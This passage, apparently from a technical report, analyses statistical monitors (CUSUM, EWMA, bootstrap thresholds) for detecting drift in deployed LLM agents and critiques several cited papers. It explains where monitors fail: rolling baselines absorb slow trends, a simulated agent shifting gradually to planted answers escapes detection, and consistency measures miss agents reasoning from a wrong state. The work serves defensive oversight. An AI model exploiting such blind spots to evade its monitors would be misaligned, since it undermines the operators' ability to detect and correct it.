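A correlation of only 0.2 multiplies the variance by 1.5, exactly the size of the error from splitting the top-tier baseline in half. With 127 equally varied directions, the matched bootstrap would therefore also flag about 94% of unchanged agents. A correlation of 0.5 triples the variance. A self-baseline from a single conversation can therefore introduce an error as large as the one that matching the sample sizes removes.

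Nila Narayanan and Nagaraj list this among their open problems and suggest a block bootstrap, which draws runs of consecutive outputs instead of single ones and so preserves most of the similarity between neighbours. The method needs many blocks, each longer than the stretch over which outputs resemble each other. A baseline of 500 outputs contains 50 separate blocks of ten, but a baseline of ten outputs contains only two blocks of five, which is too few for a useful estimate.

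The operator can also use only outputs that are far enough apart to be nearly independent. If that means every fifth reply, a ten-round baseline contains only two usable replies.

### Pooling baselines across agents

The 40 agents in the example have 400 baseline outputs between them. If the company puts all the scores into one null distribution, the smallest possible p-value falls from 1/11 to 1/401, or 0.25%. This eases the rank limit, but it assumes that all the agents vary to the same degree.

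Suppose half of the agents are steady, with ordinary distances averaging 0.09 and a standard deviation of 0.03. The other half are more variable, with an average of 0.34 and a standard deviation of 0.10. (The averages come from Luo and Laban's simulated conversations.) If the distances are normally distributed within each group, a pooled threshold with an overall false-alarm rate of 5% is 0.47. The false-alarm rate is then 10% for the variable agents and almost zero for the steady ones. A steady agent's distance would have to reach about five times its ordinary average to trigger an alarm.

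Dividing each score by the agent's own baseline average, as in the example log, removes much of this difference. Pooling then requires only that the agents' scores be distributed the same way relative to their averages. The division adds some error because ten scores give only a rough average, with a standard error of about 8% for the ten scores listed earlier. The company can also pool only agents with the same job, with or without this division.

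The 400 scores are also not independent, because ten come from each agent and outputs from one agent resemble each other more than outputs from different agents do. The pool may contain little more information than 40 independent scores would, so a p-value of 0.25% is too precise.

A pool of later scores helps when every agent's score rises as its conversation gets longer. The company can compare an agent's score at round 40 with the other agents' scores at round 40, which have risen too. This is a form of peer comparison, and some of the peers may have drifted. A rank test at 5% among 40 agents flags the two highest scores in every round, even if no agent has drifted, so it could never flag all four drifting agents in the same round.

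### A borrowed threshold of 0.877

A company with too little data of its own may be tempted to use a published threshold. *Qualixar OS* (Bhardwaj, 2026) describes a platform that runs teams of agents and uses such a threshold to monitor the LLM judges that score their work. The platform compares each judge's recent scores with its earlier ones using the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If the divergence exceeds 0.877, the judge temporarily loses its vote. The paper credits this threshold to earlier work on a system called AgentAssert and describes it as calibrated across 18,000 agent sessions.

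The paper does not state the base of the logarithm in the divergence. With natural logarithms the divergence cannot exceed 0.693, so the monitor could never flag anything. With base 2 the maximum is 1, and the monitor can flag a judge, but only after an extreme change. For example, a judge that gives only high and low scores and switches from 98% high to 98% low has a divergence of 0.859 bits, which is too small to be flagged, so it keeps its vote.

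The earlier work does not support the 0.877 figure either. *Agent Behavioral Contracts* (Bhardwaj, 2026) introduces written contracts for agents and AgentAssert, the software that enforces them. A contract contains hard constraints, which the agent must never break, and soft constraints, which it may break if it recovers within a set number of steps. The experiments covered 1,980 sessions, not 18,000, and none of their results is 0.877. The paper leaves each deployment to set its own drift thresholds and describes typical values only as "low single-digit and mid-range", on a scale that ends at 1. Its sensitivity analysis varied weights by 20% and did not test a divergence threshold.

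The most likely explanation is a confusion of symbols. *Qualixar OS* writes its divergence threshold as Θ, the symbol *Agent Behavioral Contracts* uses for a reliability index that combines compliance, low drift, recovery and resistance to stress. Higher values of that index are better, and the AgentAssert documentation treats a value of at least 0.90 as ready for deployment, so a reliability index of 0.877 would fall just short. *Qualixar OS* itself calls Θ the reliability index when it reviews the earlier work.

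Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) report 18,000 missions in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, but they measured how often two agents fail on the same mission. That paper appeared in August, four months after *Qualixar OS*.

Even a correctly copied drift threshold from this work would not be a divergence threshold. The drift score in *Agent Behavioral Contracts* is a weighted sum:

drift = w₁ × share of constraints broken + w₂ × divergence from reference behaviour

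Bhardwaj and colleagues give default weights of 0.6 for broken constraints and 0.4 for behavioural divergence. An agent that broke no constraints could therefore score at most 0.4, however much its behaviour changed. Even at maximum divergence, an agent would have to break about 80% of its constraints, weighted by importance, to reach 0.877.

The reported scores seem to contain no divergence. For each of the seven models in the main experiment, the drift score equals the average of the shares of hard and soft constraints broken, to within rounding. Mistral Large 3, for example, broke 11.8% of the hard constraints and 19.0% of the soft ones, which averages to 15.4%, and its reported drift is 0.154. These scores measure how often agents broke the rules, so they cannot be used to calibrate a monitor for changes in behaviour.

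*Agent Behavioral Contracts* also offers a theoretical route to a threshold. Like Dongre and colleagues, Bhardwaj models drift as settling at a level, here the one where a steady push away from the contract balances a correction proportional to the current drift:

dD = (α − γD) dt + σ dW

Here α is the push, γ the strength of the correction and σ the size of the random noise dW. In the long run the score varies around α/γ with a standard deviation of s = σ/√(2γ), and the chance that it exceeds this average by more than η is at most exp(−η²/2s²). For a false-alarm rate of 5%, that bound puts the threshold 2.45 standard deviations above the average. This is cautious, because the score is normally distributed in this model, so a threshold of 1.64 standard deviations would be enough.

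The formula is useful only if the score settles. In the model, the average score moves fastest at the start and then levels off. In 12-turn sessions, however, GPT-5.2's score stayed near 0.083 for eight turns and then doubled to 0.169 by the last. The experiment also did not give drift scores to agents without contracts, so it cannot show that the contracts kept drift down.

A company monitoring its judges could instead calculate a threshold from its own sample sizes. Suppose a judge uses five scores and the monitor compares 50 early scores with 50 later ones. If the scores are independent, the chi-square approximation for the divergence gives a 5% threshold of 0.047 nats, or 0.068 bits, about one thirteenth of 0.877.

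## Raising alarms over many rounds

A threshold that is right for one comparison produces too many false alarms when the monitor repeats the comparison every round. In the example log, the monitor checks each agent 50 times. If an unchanged agent has a 5% chance of a false alarm at each check, and the checks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%.

Factories face the same problem when they measure a product every few minutes, and they use statistical process control to handle it. In *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, Xie (2026) argues that monitoring a deployed LLM is the same kind of problem, because the operator needs to know whether the system has changed, not just whether one answer is good.

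### False alarms per round, per agent and per log

If the false-alarm rate is α per round and rounds are independent, an agent's chance of at least one false alarm over n rounds is 1 − (1 − α)ⁿ. This is the false-alarm rate per agent, or per conversation if each agent has only one conversation.

| False-alarm rate per round | Rate per agent over 50 rounds | Unchanged agents flagged, out of 36 |
|---|---|---|
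| 5% | 92% | 33 |
| 1% | 39% | 14 |
| 0.1% | 5% | 2 |

A false-alarm rate of 5% per agent therefore requires a rate of about 0.1% per round. A false-alarm rate of 5% for the whole log, which has 1,800 checks on unchanged agents, requires about one in 35,000 per check. Ranking a new score against an agent's baseline scores cannot get near these rates, because even 0.1% would require 999 baseline scores.

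In *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset*, Itkin (2026) makes the same conversion for a monitor that reads an LLM's output token by token and raises an alarm when the model starts making things up. The texts averaged about 120 tokens, so a false-alarm rate of 1% per text would require roughly 0.01% per token.

### Run length and detection delay

The average run length to a false alarm is the mean number of rounds an unchanged agent completes before the monitor flags it. If checks are independent and each round has a false-alarm probability of α, this average is 1/α, so a 1% rate gives 100 rounds. The average is a little misleading because run lengths vary so much. At this rate, the monitor flags half of unchanged agents within 69 rounds and one in ten within 11.

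Detection delay needs similar care, because a monitor misses some of the agents that drift, and a short average delay can mean that it catches only the easy cases. One of Itkin's monitors raised the alarm an average of 11.5 tokens after the model began to make things up, but this average covers only the 24% of cases that it caught. When Itkin counted each miss as a delay lasting to the end of the text, the averages for the monitors tested were between 56 and 66 tokens.

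### Four rules for raising a flag

All four rules start from a standardised score, z = (x − μ)/σ, where x is the drift score and μ and σ are its mean and standard deviation when the agent has not changed.

The simplest rule flags the agent when a single score z exceeds a limit L. With L = 3, this is the three-sigma rule. It uses only the current round's score, so ten scores of 2.5 in a row raise no flag.

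A persistence rule flags the agent only when r scores in a row exceed the limit. If each score of an unchanged agent exceeds it with probability p, independently of the others, the average run length to a false alarm is

(1 − pʳ) / (pʳ (1 − p))

If an unchanged agent has a 5% chance of a high score in each round, requiring three high scores in a row raises the average time to a false alarm from 20 rounds to about 8,400. Rath's Agent Stability Index uses a rule like this, but with three consecutive windows instead of rounds. The drawback is that a single ordinary score among high ones restarts the count.

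An exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA) gives the latest score a weight of λ and everything before it a weight of 1 − λ:

Eₜ = λzₜ + (1 − λ)Eₜ₋₁

The method starts E at zero and flags the agent when E exceeds L√(λ/(2 − λ)). The square root is the standard deviation of E after many rounds, which is smaller than that of a single score because averaging removes some of the noise. With λ = 0.2 and L = 2.938, the limit is 0.98. Fernandez's monitor smooths its score this way but does not use this formula to set its threshold.

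The cumulative sum (CUSUM) adds up the amounts by which scores exceed an allowance k, and never falls below zero:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + zₜ − k)

The method flags the agent when the running sum S exceeds the threshold h. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, recommends setting k to half the shift δ that the operator most wants to detect. This choice comes from comparing how likely a score z is if the mean has risen to δ with how likely it is if the mean is still zero. If scores are normally distributed, the logarithm of the ratio of these likelihoods is δ(z − δ/2), so adding up z − δ/2 accumulates evidence for a change. Stopping the sum at zero prevents a long quiet period from pushing it far below zero, which would delay a later alarm.

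### CUSUM by hand

Suppose an agent produces the ten scores below and drifts after round 4. The CUSUM uses k = 0.5 and h = 5.

| Round | Score z | z − 0.5 | CUSUM | EWMA (λ = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.4 | −0.9 | 0 | −0.08 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.18 |
| 3 | −0.9 | −1.4 | 0 | −0.04 |
| 4 | 0.3 | −0.2 | 0 | 0.03 |
| 5 | 1.7 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.36 |
| 6 | 1.1 | 0.6 | 1.8 | 0.51 |
| 7 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 3.3 | 0.81 |
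| 8 | 0.4 | −0.1 | 3.2 | 0.73 |
| 9 | 1.9 | 1.4 | 4.6 | 0.96 |
| 10 | 1.6 | 1.1 | 5.7 | 1.09 |

In round 3, the sum would be 0.7 − 1.4 = −0.7, so it returns to zero. It starts climbing in round 5 and raises a flag in round 10, when it passes 5. The EWMA passes its limit of 0.98 in the same round. No single score comes close to 3, so the three-sigma rule raises no flag.

### How quickly each rule finds a shift

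The textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* lists average run lengths for three of these rules. The table below adds run lengths, calculated from the formula above, for a persistence rule that requires three scores in a row beyond 1.2.

| Shift (standard deviations) | Three-sigma rule | Three in a row beyond 1.2 | EWMA | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 370 | 370 | 465 | 465 |
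| 0.5 | 155 | 91 | 40 | 38 |
| 1 | 44 | 21 | 10.4 | 10.4 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 4.9 | 3.7 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 3.2 | 2.4 | 2.6 |

The three-sigma rule takes 44 rounds on average to detect a shift of one standard deviation. CUSUM takes about 10 and also raises fewer false alarms. The figure of 44 comes from the 2.28% probability that a score exceeds 3 after the shift, since 1/0.0228 is 43.9. The statistical software company JMP gives the same figures for CUSUM as *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*.

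Lowering h from 5 to 4 shortens the CUSUM delay to about 8.4 rounds, but by a standard approximation it also cuts the average number of rounds before a false alarm from 465 to about 170. For a comparison at equal false-alarm rates, h should be about 4.77, which gives a delay of 9.9 rounds.

These run lengths are for charts that raise alarms in both directions. A drift monitor usually needs only the upper limit. Dropping the lower limit doubles the average run before a false alarm, to 741 rounds for the three-sigma rule and about 931 for CUSUM, and hardly affects the detection delays. CUSUM would then flag about 5% of unchanged agents over 50 rounds.

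The three-sigma rule works better than CUSUM for large shifts, so the textbook suggests running both. However, each extra rule adds false alarms, and the operator has to raise the limits to compensate.

The delays are also calculated for a shift that is present from the first check. For such a shift of one standard deviation, starting CUSUM at h/2 instead of zero cuts the delay from 10.4 rounds to 6.35. It shortens the average run to a false alarm only from 465 rounds to 430. This head start would suit agents that change soon after their baseline ends, but it does little for later changes.

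The rules also differ on the four drifting agents in the example log. If we ignore noise and assume that all four have the standard deviation of 0.26 found for one agent's baseline scores, CUSUM flags agent B in round 26, about 15 rounds before its score passes the threshold of 2.0. It flags agent C, whose score never reaches 2.0, by round 27.

### What fewer false alarms cost

Itkin uses a classical lower limit on the delay. As the average run length to a false alarm becomes long, no rule can have an average delay much below

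ln(average run length) / D

where D is the information that each round provides about the change, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For normally distributed scores and a shift of δ standard deviations, D = δ²/2. The formula is too rough to predict the delays in the table, but it describes well how they change. Doubling the run length to a false alarm costs only about 1.4 rounds of extra delay when the shift is one standard deviation. Halving the shift makes the delay about four times as long.

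A better drift score may therefore help more than a better rule. In Itkin's experiment, replacing a simple score with a more flexible one cut the delay from 30.8 tokens to 17.9, and adding CUSUM then cut it to 13.4. (These delays again cover only the cases that each monitor caught.)

### A mean and spread estimated from ten rounds

The run lengths above assume that the operator knows μ and σ exactly. Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026), in *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, give the exact false-alarm rate for a single check when both come from w independent, normally distributed scores:

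α = P(|T| > L√(w/(w + 1)))

Here T follows Student's t-distribution with w − 1 degrees of freedom. For the two-sided three-sigma rule, the rate is 0.27% if μ and σ are known. It rises to 0.31% if they are estimated from 200 baseline scores, 0.46% from 50 and 1.9% from ten.

This is an average over many possible baselines, but a monitor uses the same baseline for an agent throughout, so the errors do not average out. *Guaranteed Conditional Performance of Control Charts via Bootstrap Methods* (Gandy and Kvaløy, 2011) argues that the operator should judge a chart by its performance given the baseline it actually has. With ten baseline scores, the estimated standard deviation is less than 68% of the true value for one agent in ten. A limit meant to be at 3 standard deviations is then at about 2.04 or lower, and false alarms come every 48 rounds or more often, instead of every 741. For another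 one in ten, the estimate is at least 28% too high, which puts the limit above 3.8 and makes real drift much harder to detect.

Over 50 rounds, the three-sigma rule with a known mean and standard deviation would flag 6.5% of unchanged agents, or two or three of the 36. If both were estimated from ten scores, it would flag roughly 22%, or about eight agents.

CUSUM is even more sensitive to an error in the baseline mean, because the error enters the sum every round, just as a small real shift would. The mean of ten scores has a standard error of 0.32 standard deviations. If the estimate is too low by that amount, the average run length to a false alarm drops from 741 rounds to 275 for the three-sigma rule, and from 931 to about 95 for CUSUM.

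The usual remedy is to raise the limit. Gandy and Kvaløy resample the baseline to find a limit that achieves the intended run length with a chosen probability, such as 90%. In the textbook's example, which has 100 baseline observations, this raises L for the EWMA from 2.938 to 3.384. The textbook says the correction adds only slightly to the detection delay, but illustrates this with a single simulated run. A baseline of ten rounds would need a much larger correction. Pooling the standard deviation across similar agents would also help, but each agent's mean would still depend on its own ten rounds.

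The tables assume a normal distribution, so drift scores with a long upper tail cause a further error. *Distribution-free cumulative sum control charts using bootstrap-based control limits* (2009) replaces the tables with limits computed from resampled baseline data. The limit varies with the number of rounds since the CUSUM was last at zero, up to a maximum number of rounds, and is constant after that. Like a quantile threshold, this method needs a long baseline.

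### When successive rounds are correlated

Correlation between scores has opposite effects on different rules. Under the single-score rule, the expected number of false alarms stays the same, but they come in clusters, so they affect fewer agents. The formula 1 − (1 − α)ⁿ therefore overstates the chance that an agent has at least one false alarm. Itkin's conversion from texts to tokens has the same problem, because it treats 120 tokens as 120 independent chances of a false alarm, although one of the scores had a correlation of 0.94 between neighbouring tokens.

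Rules that combine several rounds produce more false alarms when successive scores are positively correlated. A score that is high by chance is then likely to be followed by another high score, and runs of high scores trigger persistence rules, EWMA and CUSUM. By a rough calculation, a correlation of 0.2 between successive scores cuts the average time before CUSUM raises a false alarm from 931 rounds to about 170, and a correlation of 0.5 cuts it to a few dozen.

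Formulas that correct for correlation may be inaccurate when detection delays are short. In Itkin's data, the correction for long runs predicted a delay of about 126 tokens. In the cases the monitor caught, it took only 11.5 tokens, because it detected them before the correlation had decayed.

Calibrating the rule on complete conversations is more reliable. The operator runs the agent in test conversations where nothing changes, with the same length and ten-round baseline as the real ones, and records the highest CUSUM value in each. Setting h so that only 5% of these maxima exceed it gives a false-alarm rate of 5% per conversation. This accounts for repeated checks, correlation, long tails and the short baseline. By the same ranking argument as before, the operator needs at least 19 test conversations, and many more for a stable estimate.

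### Thresholds that adapt during monitoring

A monitor can adjust the threshold as alarms come in instead of calibrating it in advance. *Adaptive Accountability in Networked MAS* (Alqithami, 2025) combines such a threshold with CUSUM to monitor multi-agent systems (MAS). The agents in its experiments were simulated reinforcement learners, not LLMs, and they shared resources or paid into a common fund.

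In the paper's pseudocode, the threshold h changes after each round by

hₜ₊₁ = hₜ + ηₜ(aₜ − α)

Here aₜ is 1 if the monitor raised an alarm and 0 otherwise, α is the intended alarm rate, and ηₜ = t^(−0.6) is a step size that shrinks over time. With α = 5%, an alarm raises the threshold by 0.95ηₜ and a round without an alarm lowers it by 0.05ηₜ.

Let p(h) be the probability of an alarm at threshold h. The threshold changes by ηₜ(p(h) − α) on average, so it rises when alarms are more frequent than the intended rate α and falls when they are less frequent. Since raising the threshold makes alarms rarer, the threshold moves towards the value where p(h) = α and the average change is zero.

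The section of the paper that presents the guarantee prints a different update:

hₜ₊₁ = hₜ + ηₜ(1{Sₜ < hₜ} − α)

The term 1{Sₜ < hₜ} equals 1 when there is no alarm, so this version raises the threshold after every quiet round. Its average change is ηₜ(1 − p(h) − α), which is zero only when the monitor raises an alarm in 95% of rounds. This balance is unstable because alarms are rarer at any higher threshold, so the threshold rises further. A threshold that starts at 5 would reach about 14.5 after 50 quiet rounds, and the false-alarm rate would tend to zero instead of α. The proof in the appendix has the correct balance point, p(h) = α, but its sign also makes the threshold move away from that point.

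The pseudocode is probably what Alqithami intended, since the accompanying text describes raising the threshold when alarms are too frequent. The reported delays are also inconsistent, with a median of 9 steps in the theoretical section and 71 in the experiments.

Even the correct version is of little use in a short log. A target of 5% per round means about one false alarm every 20 rounds. With a target of 0.1%, 50 quiet rounds lower the threshold by only 0.01, so the alarms depend almost entirely on its starting value.

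### Adapting to the drift itself

An adaptive threshold also rises after correct alarms, because the monitor cannot distinguish them from false ones. Suppose an agent's scores rise permanently by one standard deviation and the target alarm rate is 5% per round. With k = 0.5, the correct update would eventually raise the CUSUM threshold from about 1.5 to about 10. The drifted agent would then trigger one alarm every 20 rounds, the same rate as before the drift.

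With a rolling baseline, recalculated from the last w rounds, a sudden change likewise stops showing as a deviation once the window contains only the new behaviour. Helm and colleagues point out that CUSUM has the same problem if its reference moves in the same way, because it accumulates evidence of the shift only while the new behaviour is filling the window.

A steady trend can escape even when it is steep. Suppose the score rises by s every round and there is no other variation. The latest score is then s(w + 1)/2 above the window's average, and the window's standard deviation is s√(w(w + 1)/12). Dividing one by the other gives

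√3 × √((w + 1)/w)

The slope s cancels out, and for a window of 20 rounds the score is 1.77. Once the trend fills the window, the score therefore stays below a limit of three standard deviations, however steep the trend is. A steep trend can still raise a flag when it begins, while most of the rounds in the window are normal.

Helm and colleagues simulated the problem with five LLM agents that answered questions and learned from each other while some of the correct answers changed. Alarm limits calculated from a fixed period produced repeated false alarms as the agents learned. Limits calculated from the latest 200 rounds avoided most of these, and also detected an agent that gradually shifted to giving planted answers over 10 rounds. When the same shift took 800 rounds, the scores stayed mostly within the limits, even though the other agents' accuracy declined.

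One conjecture is that no monitor can both ignore legitimate learning and detect every hostile change. An operator can still cap the adaptive threshold and run a CUSUM with a frozen baseline alongside it, if someone has time to review the extra flags.

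## How much change one conversation can reveal

The textbook detection delays for CUSUM assume a well-known baseline and unlimited time, but a single conversation may have neither. Şenol measured what monitors can detect within 100 turns, using conversations in which a program computed the correct answer at every turn.

### One hundred turns with a known answer

Şenol ran 30 conversations with each of three small or older models: GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3 70B and Gemma 3 12B. In each conversation, the user reported events that changed a budget, warehouse stocks, the contents of laboratory containers or a chain of project deadlines. Every turn ended with one question about the current state, such as a total, a maximum or a what-if.

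Accuracy could fall simply because later questions are harder. To rule this out, Şenol built a ladder of 12 difficulty levels and tested each model on single questions to find which levels were easy, medium or hard for it. The targets were 75% to 92% correct on easy questions and 35% to 65% on hard ones. Each model then had the same schedule:

| Conversations | Difficulty of the questions |
|---|---|
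| 6 | Easy throughout |
| 6 | Hard throughout |
| 6 | Rises from easy to hard in two steps, at turns 34 and 68 |
| 6 | Jumps from easy to hard at turn 51 |
| 6 | Rises to hard at turn 34 and returns to easy at turn 67 |

The 12 conversations in the first two rows are stationary, meaning they contain no planned change. The other 18 test whether a monitor detects one.

The models worked through every conversation in two ways. With full history, the model received the whole transcript, including its own earlier replies, whether right or wrong. With a state summary, it received only the new message and a correct record of the current state, which the program kept. If the user asked how many crates of a part were in warehouse B, the summary contained the current stock but not the earlier deliveries and answers.

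### Accuracy falls from 0.6 to 0.1

With full history, the other two models collapsed much as GPT-4o-mini did:

| Model | Full history, turns 1–5 | Full history, turns 6–20 | Full history, turns 21–100 | State summary, turns 21–100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.61 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.65 |
| Llama-3 70B | 0.60 | 0.31 | 0.11 | 0.69 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.61 | 0.31 | 0.08 | 0.71 |

Most of the collapse happens by turn 20, which leaves no period of normal accuracy to use as a baseline. Harder questions cannot explain the collapse, because in the conversations that stayed easy throughout, accuracy after turn 20 was 0.10 to 0.14 with full history and 0.82 to 0.86 with the summary.

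The summary shortens the input, removes the model's earlier replies and corrects its mistakes all at once, so this comparison can't show which of the three helps. A smaller experiment by Şenol comes closer to isolating the effect of the replies. Şenol gave models 48 mathematics problems piece by piece, over four to nine turns, and compared models that saw their own earlier replies with models that saw only the user's messages. GPT-4o-mini solved 33 problems with its replies in view and 43 without them. Mistral-7B solved 3 with its replies and 17 without, and it often failed because it was still asking for more information at the last turn. Llama-4 Scout solved 41 with its replies and 46 without, a difference that could be due to chance.

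### Why a model with the wrong state looks steady

A deployed monitor rarely knows the correct answers, so Şenol also tracked three measures that don't need them. Two of them compare three replies that the model generated at the same turn. Consistency is how often their answers agree, and stability is how similar their texts are. Coherence is how rarely one step of a reply's reasoning contradicts the step before it. For GPT-4o-mini with full history, they changed as follows:

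| Measure | Turns 1–5 | Turns 81–100 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.61 | 0.08 |
| Stability | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| Coherence | 0.54 | 0.47 |
| Consistency | 0.79 | 0.64 |

Stability rose while nearly all the accuracy disappeared. Consistency fell, but slowly and late. Between turns 6 and 15, it rose while accuracy halved.

For example, suppose warehouse B holds 40 crates, but the model has written that it holds 30. Ten more arrive, and the user asks for the new total. The model adds 10 to 30 and answers 40, but the correct total is 50. If the monitor generates the reply three times, all three will probably give 40, because they all start from the same mistaken transcript. The reasoning contains no contradiction either, since 30 plus 10 is 40. Agreement between the replies shows how strongly the transcript determines the answer, which can be just as strongly when the transcript is wrong.

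Past errors can also cause new ones. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) had models look up numbers and add them to a running total, then edited the transcript so that a chosen share of the earlier answers was wrong. The larger that share, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. This held even for models with more than 200 billion parameters, which were almost perfect when the transcript contained no errors.

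On easier tasks, consistent agents are still more likely to be right. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026), agents that took at most two different sequences of actions over repeated runs of a task were right 82% to 87% of the time, against 41% to 65% for agents that took four or more. But on hard tasks, the scoring marked 52 of 61 consistent cases wrong, and about 70% of those appear to be genuine errors. *When Agents Commit Too Soon* (2026) found that an agent gave mostly the same wrong answer on 21 of 94 questions. A monitor that treats consistency as a sign that an agent is working well will therefore tend to fail on the hardest tasks.

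None of Şenol's measures is an embedding distance from the agent's first outputs, so the study does not directly test the drift score in the example log. That score would probably miss this failure too, because most embedding models produce nearly identical vectors for "warehouse B holds 40 crates" and "warehouse B holds 50 crates".

A more promising check is to ask the same question again without the history and compare the answers. Şenol tried a limited version on the mathematics problems, counting how often the model that could see its own replies was still asking for information when a copy without them was ready to answer. This count was only modestly good at identifying the conversations that would end that way, scoring 0.63, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. The difference between the two at the last turn before the end scored higher on its own, at 0.67, so the count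 mostly detected failures already under way. Comparing the answers themselves remains untested in this setting.

### What the detectors caught

Şenol counted a change as caught if the monitor raised an alarm within 33 turns of it, and aimed for thresholds at which the monitor would raise an alarm in at most 5% of stationary conversations. With full history, most versions of the monitor had no such threshold for accuracy, because the stationary conversations collapsed as well. The other measures caught at most 11% of the planned changes.

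The state summary removes the collapse and leaves only the planned changes. Because these are changes in the questions rather than the model, they test whether a monitor can notice a fall in accuracy, whatever caused it. Şenol developed two rules on GPT-4o-mini, froze them and applied them to the other two models. A CUSUM on accuracy, averaged over 20 turns, caught 6 of 18 changes for Llama-3 70B and 1 of 18 for Gemma 3 12B. For Llama, a rule based on coherence raised alarms in 11 of the 18 conversations with a change (61%) and 6 of the 12 without one (50%), so an alarm was very little evidence of a change. For Gemma, the same rule raised alarms in 16 of the 18 conversations with a change and 3 of the 12 without one.

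The long wait before the first possible alarm caused part of the failure, so Şenol built a second monitor without the averaging. It standardised each turn's value against turns 1 to 30, which contain no planned change, and ran a CUSUM on the result. In artificial data with a shift at turn 31, it raised an alarm by turn 33 in 45% of cases when the shift was 0.3 and in nearly all cases when it was 0.5.

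| Model | Changes caught using accuracy | Changes caught using coherence | Stationary alarms using coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 13 of 18 | 5 of 18 | 0 of 12 |
| Llama-3 70B | 14 of 18 | 5 of 18 | 1 of 12 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 15 of 18 | 8 of 18 | 0 of 12 |

The fixed baseline worked much better, but only for a monitor that has the correct answers. A monitor that used coherence, which could be computed in real use, missed two thirds of the changes and gave little advance warning. When both versions raised an alarm, the coherence alarm came first in 3 of 5 conversations for GPT-4o-mini but in only 1 of 9 for the other two models, where it was typically 10 to 27 turns late.

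Another detector in the study, ADWIN, never raised an alarm. The code had left out part of a formula, and correcting it changed none of the conclusions. A detector that can't raise an alarm will never give a false one on a stationary conversation, so Şenol sensibly advises showing that a detector raises an alarm when data of the intended length contain a change, before taking a lack of alarms to mean that nothing changed.

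### The smallest detectable drop

Even with the correct answers, one conversation contains little evidence. Suppose the monitor looks at the last n answers, each either right or wrong, and raises an alarm when the share of right answers falls below a threshold. If the answers are independent and the true accuracy is p, that share varies around p with a standard deviation of σ/√n, where σ = √(p(1 − p)). Let accuracy fall from p₀ to p₀ − δ, and write σ₀ and σ₁ for the values of σ before and after. The smallest drop the monitor can reliably detect follows in three steps:

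1. For a false-alarm rate of 5%, the threshold has to lie 1.645 standard deviations below the old accuracy, at p₀ − 1.645σ₀/√n.
2. To catch the drop 80% of the time, the new accuracy has to lie at least 0.84 of its own standard deviations below that threshold.
3. The drop must cover both distances, so δ ≥ (1.645σ₀ + 0.84σ₁)/√n.

With an accuracy of 0.8 and a window of 20 turns, σ₀ is 0.4 and the threshold is 0.8 − 1.645 × 0.4/4.47, or about 0.65. Since σ₁ depends on the new accuracy, we find the detectable drop by trial. At a new accuracy of 0.56, σ₁ is about 0.50, and the formula gives (0.66 + 0.42)/4.47 = 0.24, which matches the drop from 0.8 to 0.56. Any smaller drop will go undetected more than one time in five.

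Averaging m conversations at the same turn multiplies n by m, and so divides the smallest detectable drop by roughly √m:

| Conversations pooled | Answers in the window | One check | A check every turn from 34 to 100 | Simulated detectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 0.24 | 0.38 | About 0.5 |
| 6 | 120 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.2 |
| 18 | 360 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.1 |

The fourth column divides the 5% false-alarm rate among 67 checks. This is somewhat too strict because neighbouring windows share 19 of their 20 answers, but correlated answers would shift the true figure in the opposite direction. The last column comes from Şenol's simulation, in which thresholds were set on 12 stationary streams and the detectors had 33 turns to raise an alarm. The planned changes lowered accuracy by 0.1 to 0.3, so according to this simulation, a single conversation was too short to reveal them reliably.

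The formula slightly understates the smallest detectable drop for one conversation, because only certain false-alarm rates are possible with 20 answers. An alarm at 13 or fewer right answers has a false-alarm rate of 8.7%, and an alarm at 12 or fewer has a rate of 3.2%. With the limit at 12, the smallest detectable drop is 0.27.

The second monitor caught a change in 13 to 15 of the 18 conversations, which looks better than the simulation would predict. Twelve of the conversations contained two changes, which may have given the monitor more chances to catch one, and its threshold was too loose for Llama.

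The smallest drift a test can detect depends on the model's starting accuracy as well as the number of answers. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, compared models before and after fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples) using 30 questions in six wordings each. The smallest detectable drift was 2.8 standard errors, slightly more than in Şenol's formula because the test looks for changes in both directions. For a model that gave the wanted answer about 95% of the time, this was about 3 percentage points. For models that started at 85% or 63%, it was about 6.5 to 11 points, because answers vary more as the rate gets closer to one half. Halving the detectable drift takes four times as many questions. Kaplan also found that most of the noise came from the models and little from the LLM that scored their answers,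 so adding questions would help more than improving the scoring.

### When pooling helps

When Şenol pooled six conversations at a time, a CUSUM on accuracy detected the changes in all three schedules for both Llama and Gemma. Pooling suited these changes because they occurred at the same turn in every conversation. A new model version or system prompt might affect a company's agents in the same way.

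The example log is different because only four of its 40 agents drift, each in its own way. If one agent's accuracy fell by 0.5, the average over all 40 would fall by only 0.0125. With a 20-round window, the smallest detectable drop in that average is about 0.036, so pooling would hide the change. Even if accuracy fell in several agents at once, an alarm would not show which ones.

### Thresholds set on another model

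Şenol set the second monitor's thresholds on GPT-4o-mini and used them unchanged for the other models. When tracking accuracy, the monitor raised no alarms in GPT-4o-mini's 12 stationary conversations but raised alarms in 3 of Llama's 12. If Llama's false-alarm rate were 5%, three or more alarms would occur only about 2% of the time, so the threshold was probably too sensitive for Llama. With only 12 conversations, however, the data are compatible with a rate anywhere from about 5% to 57%.

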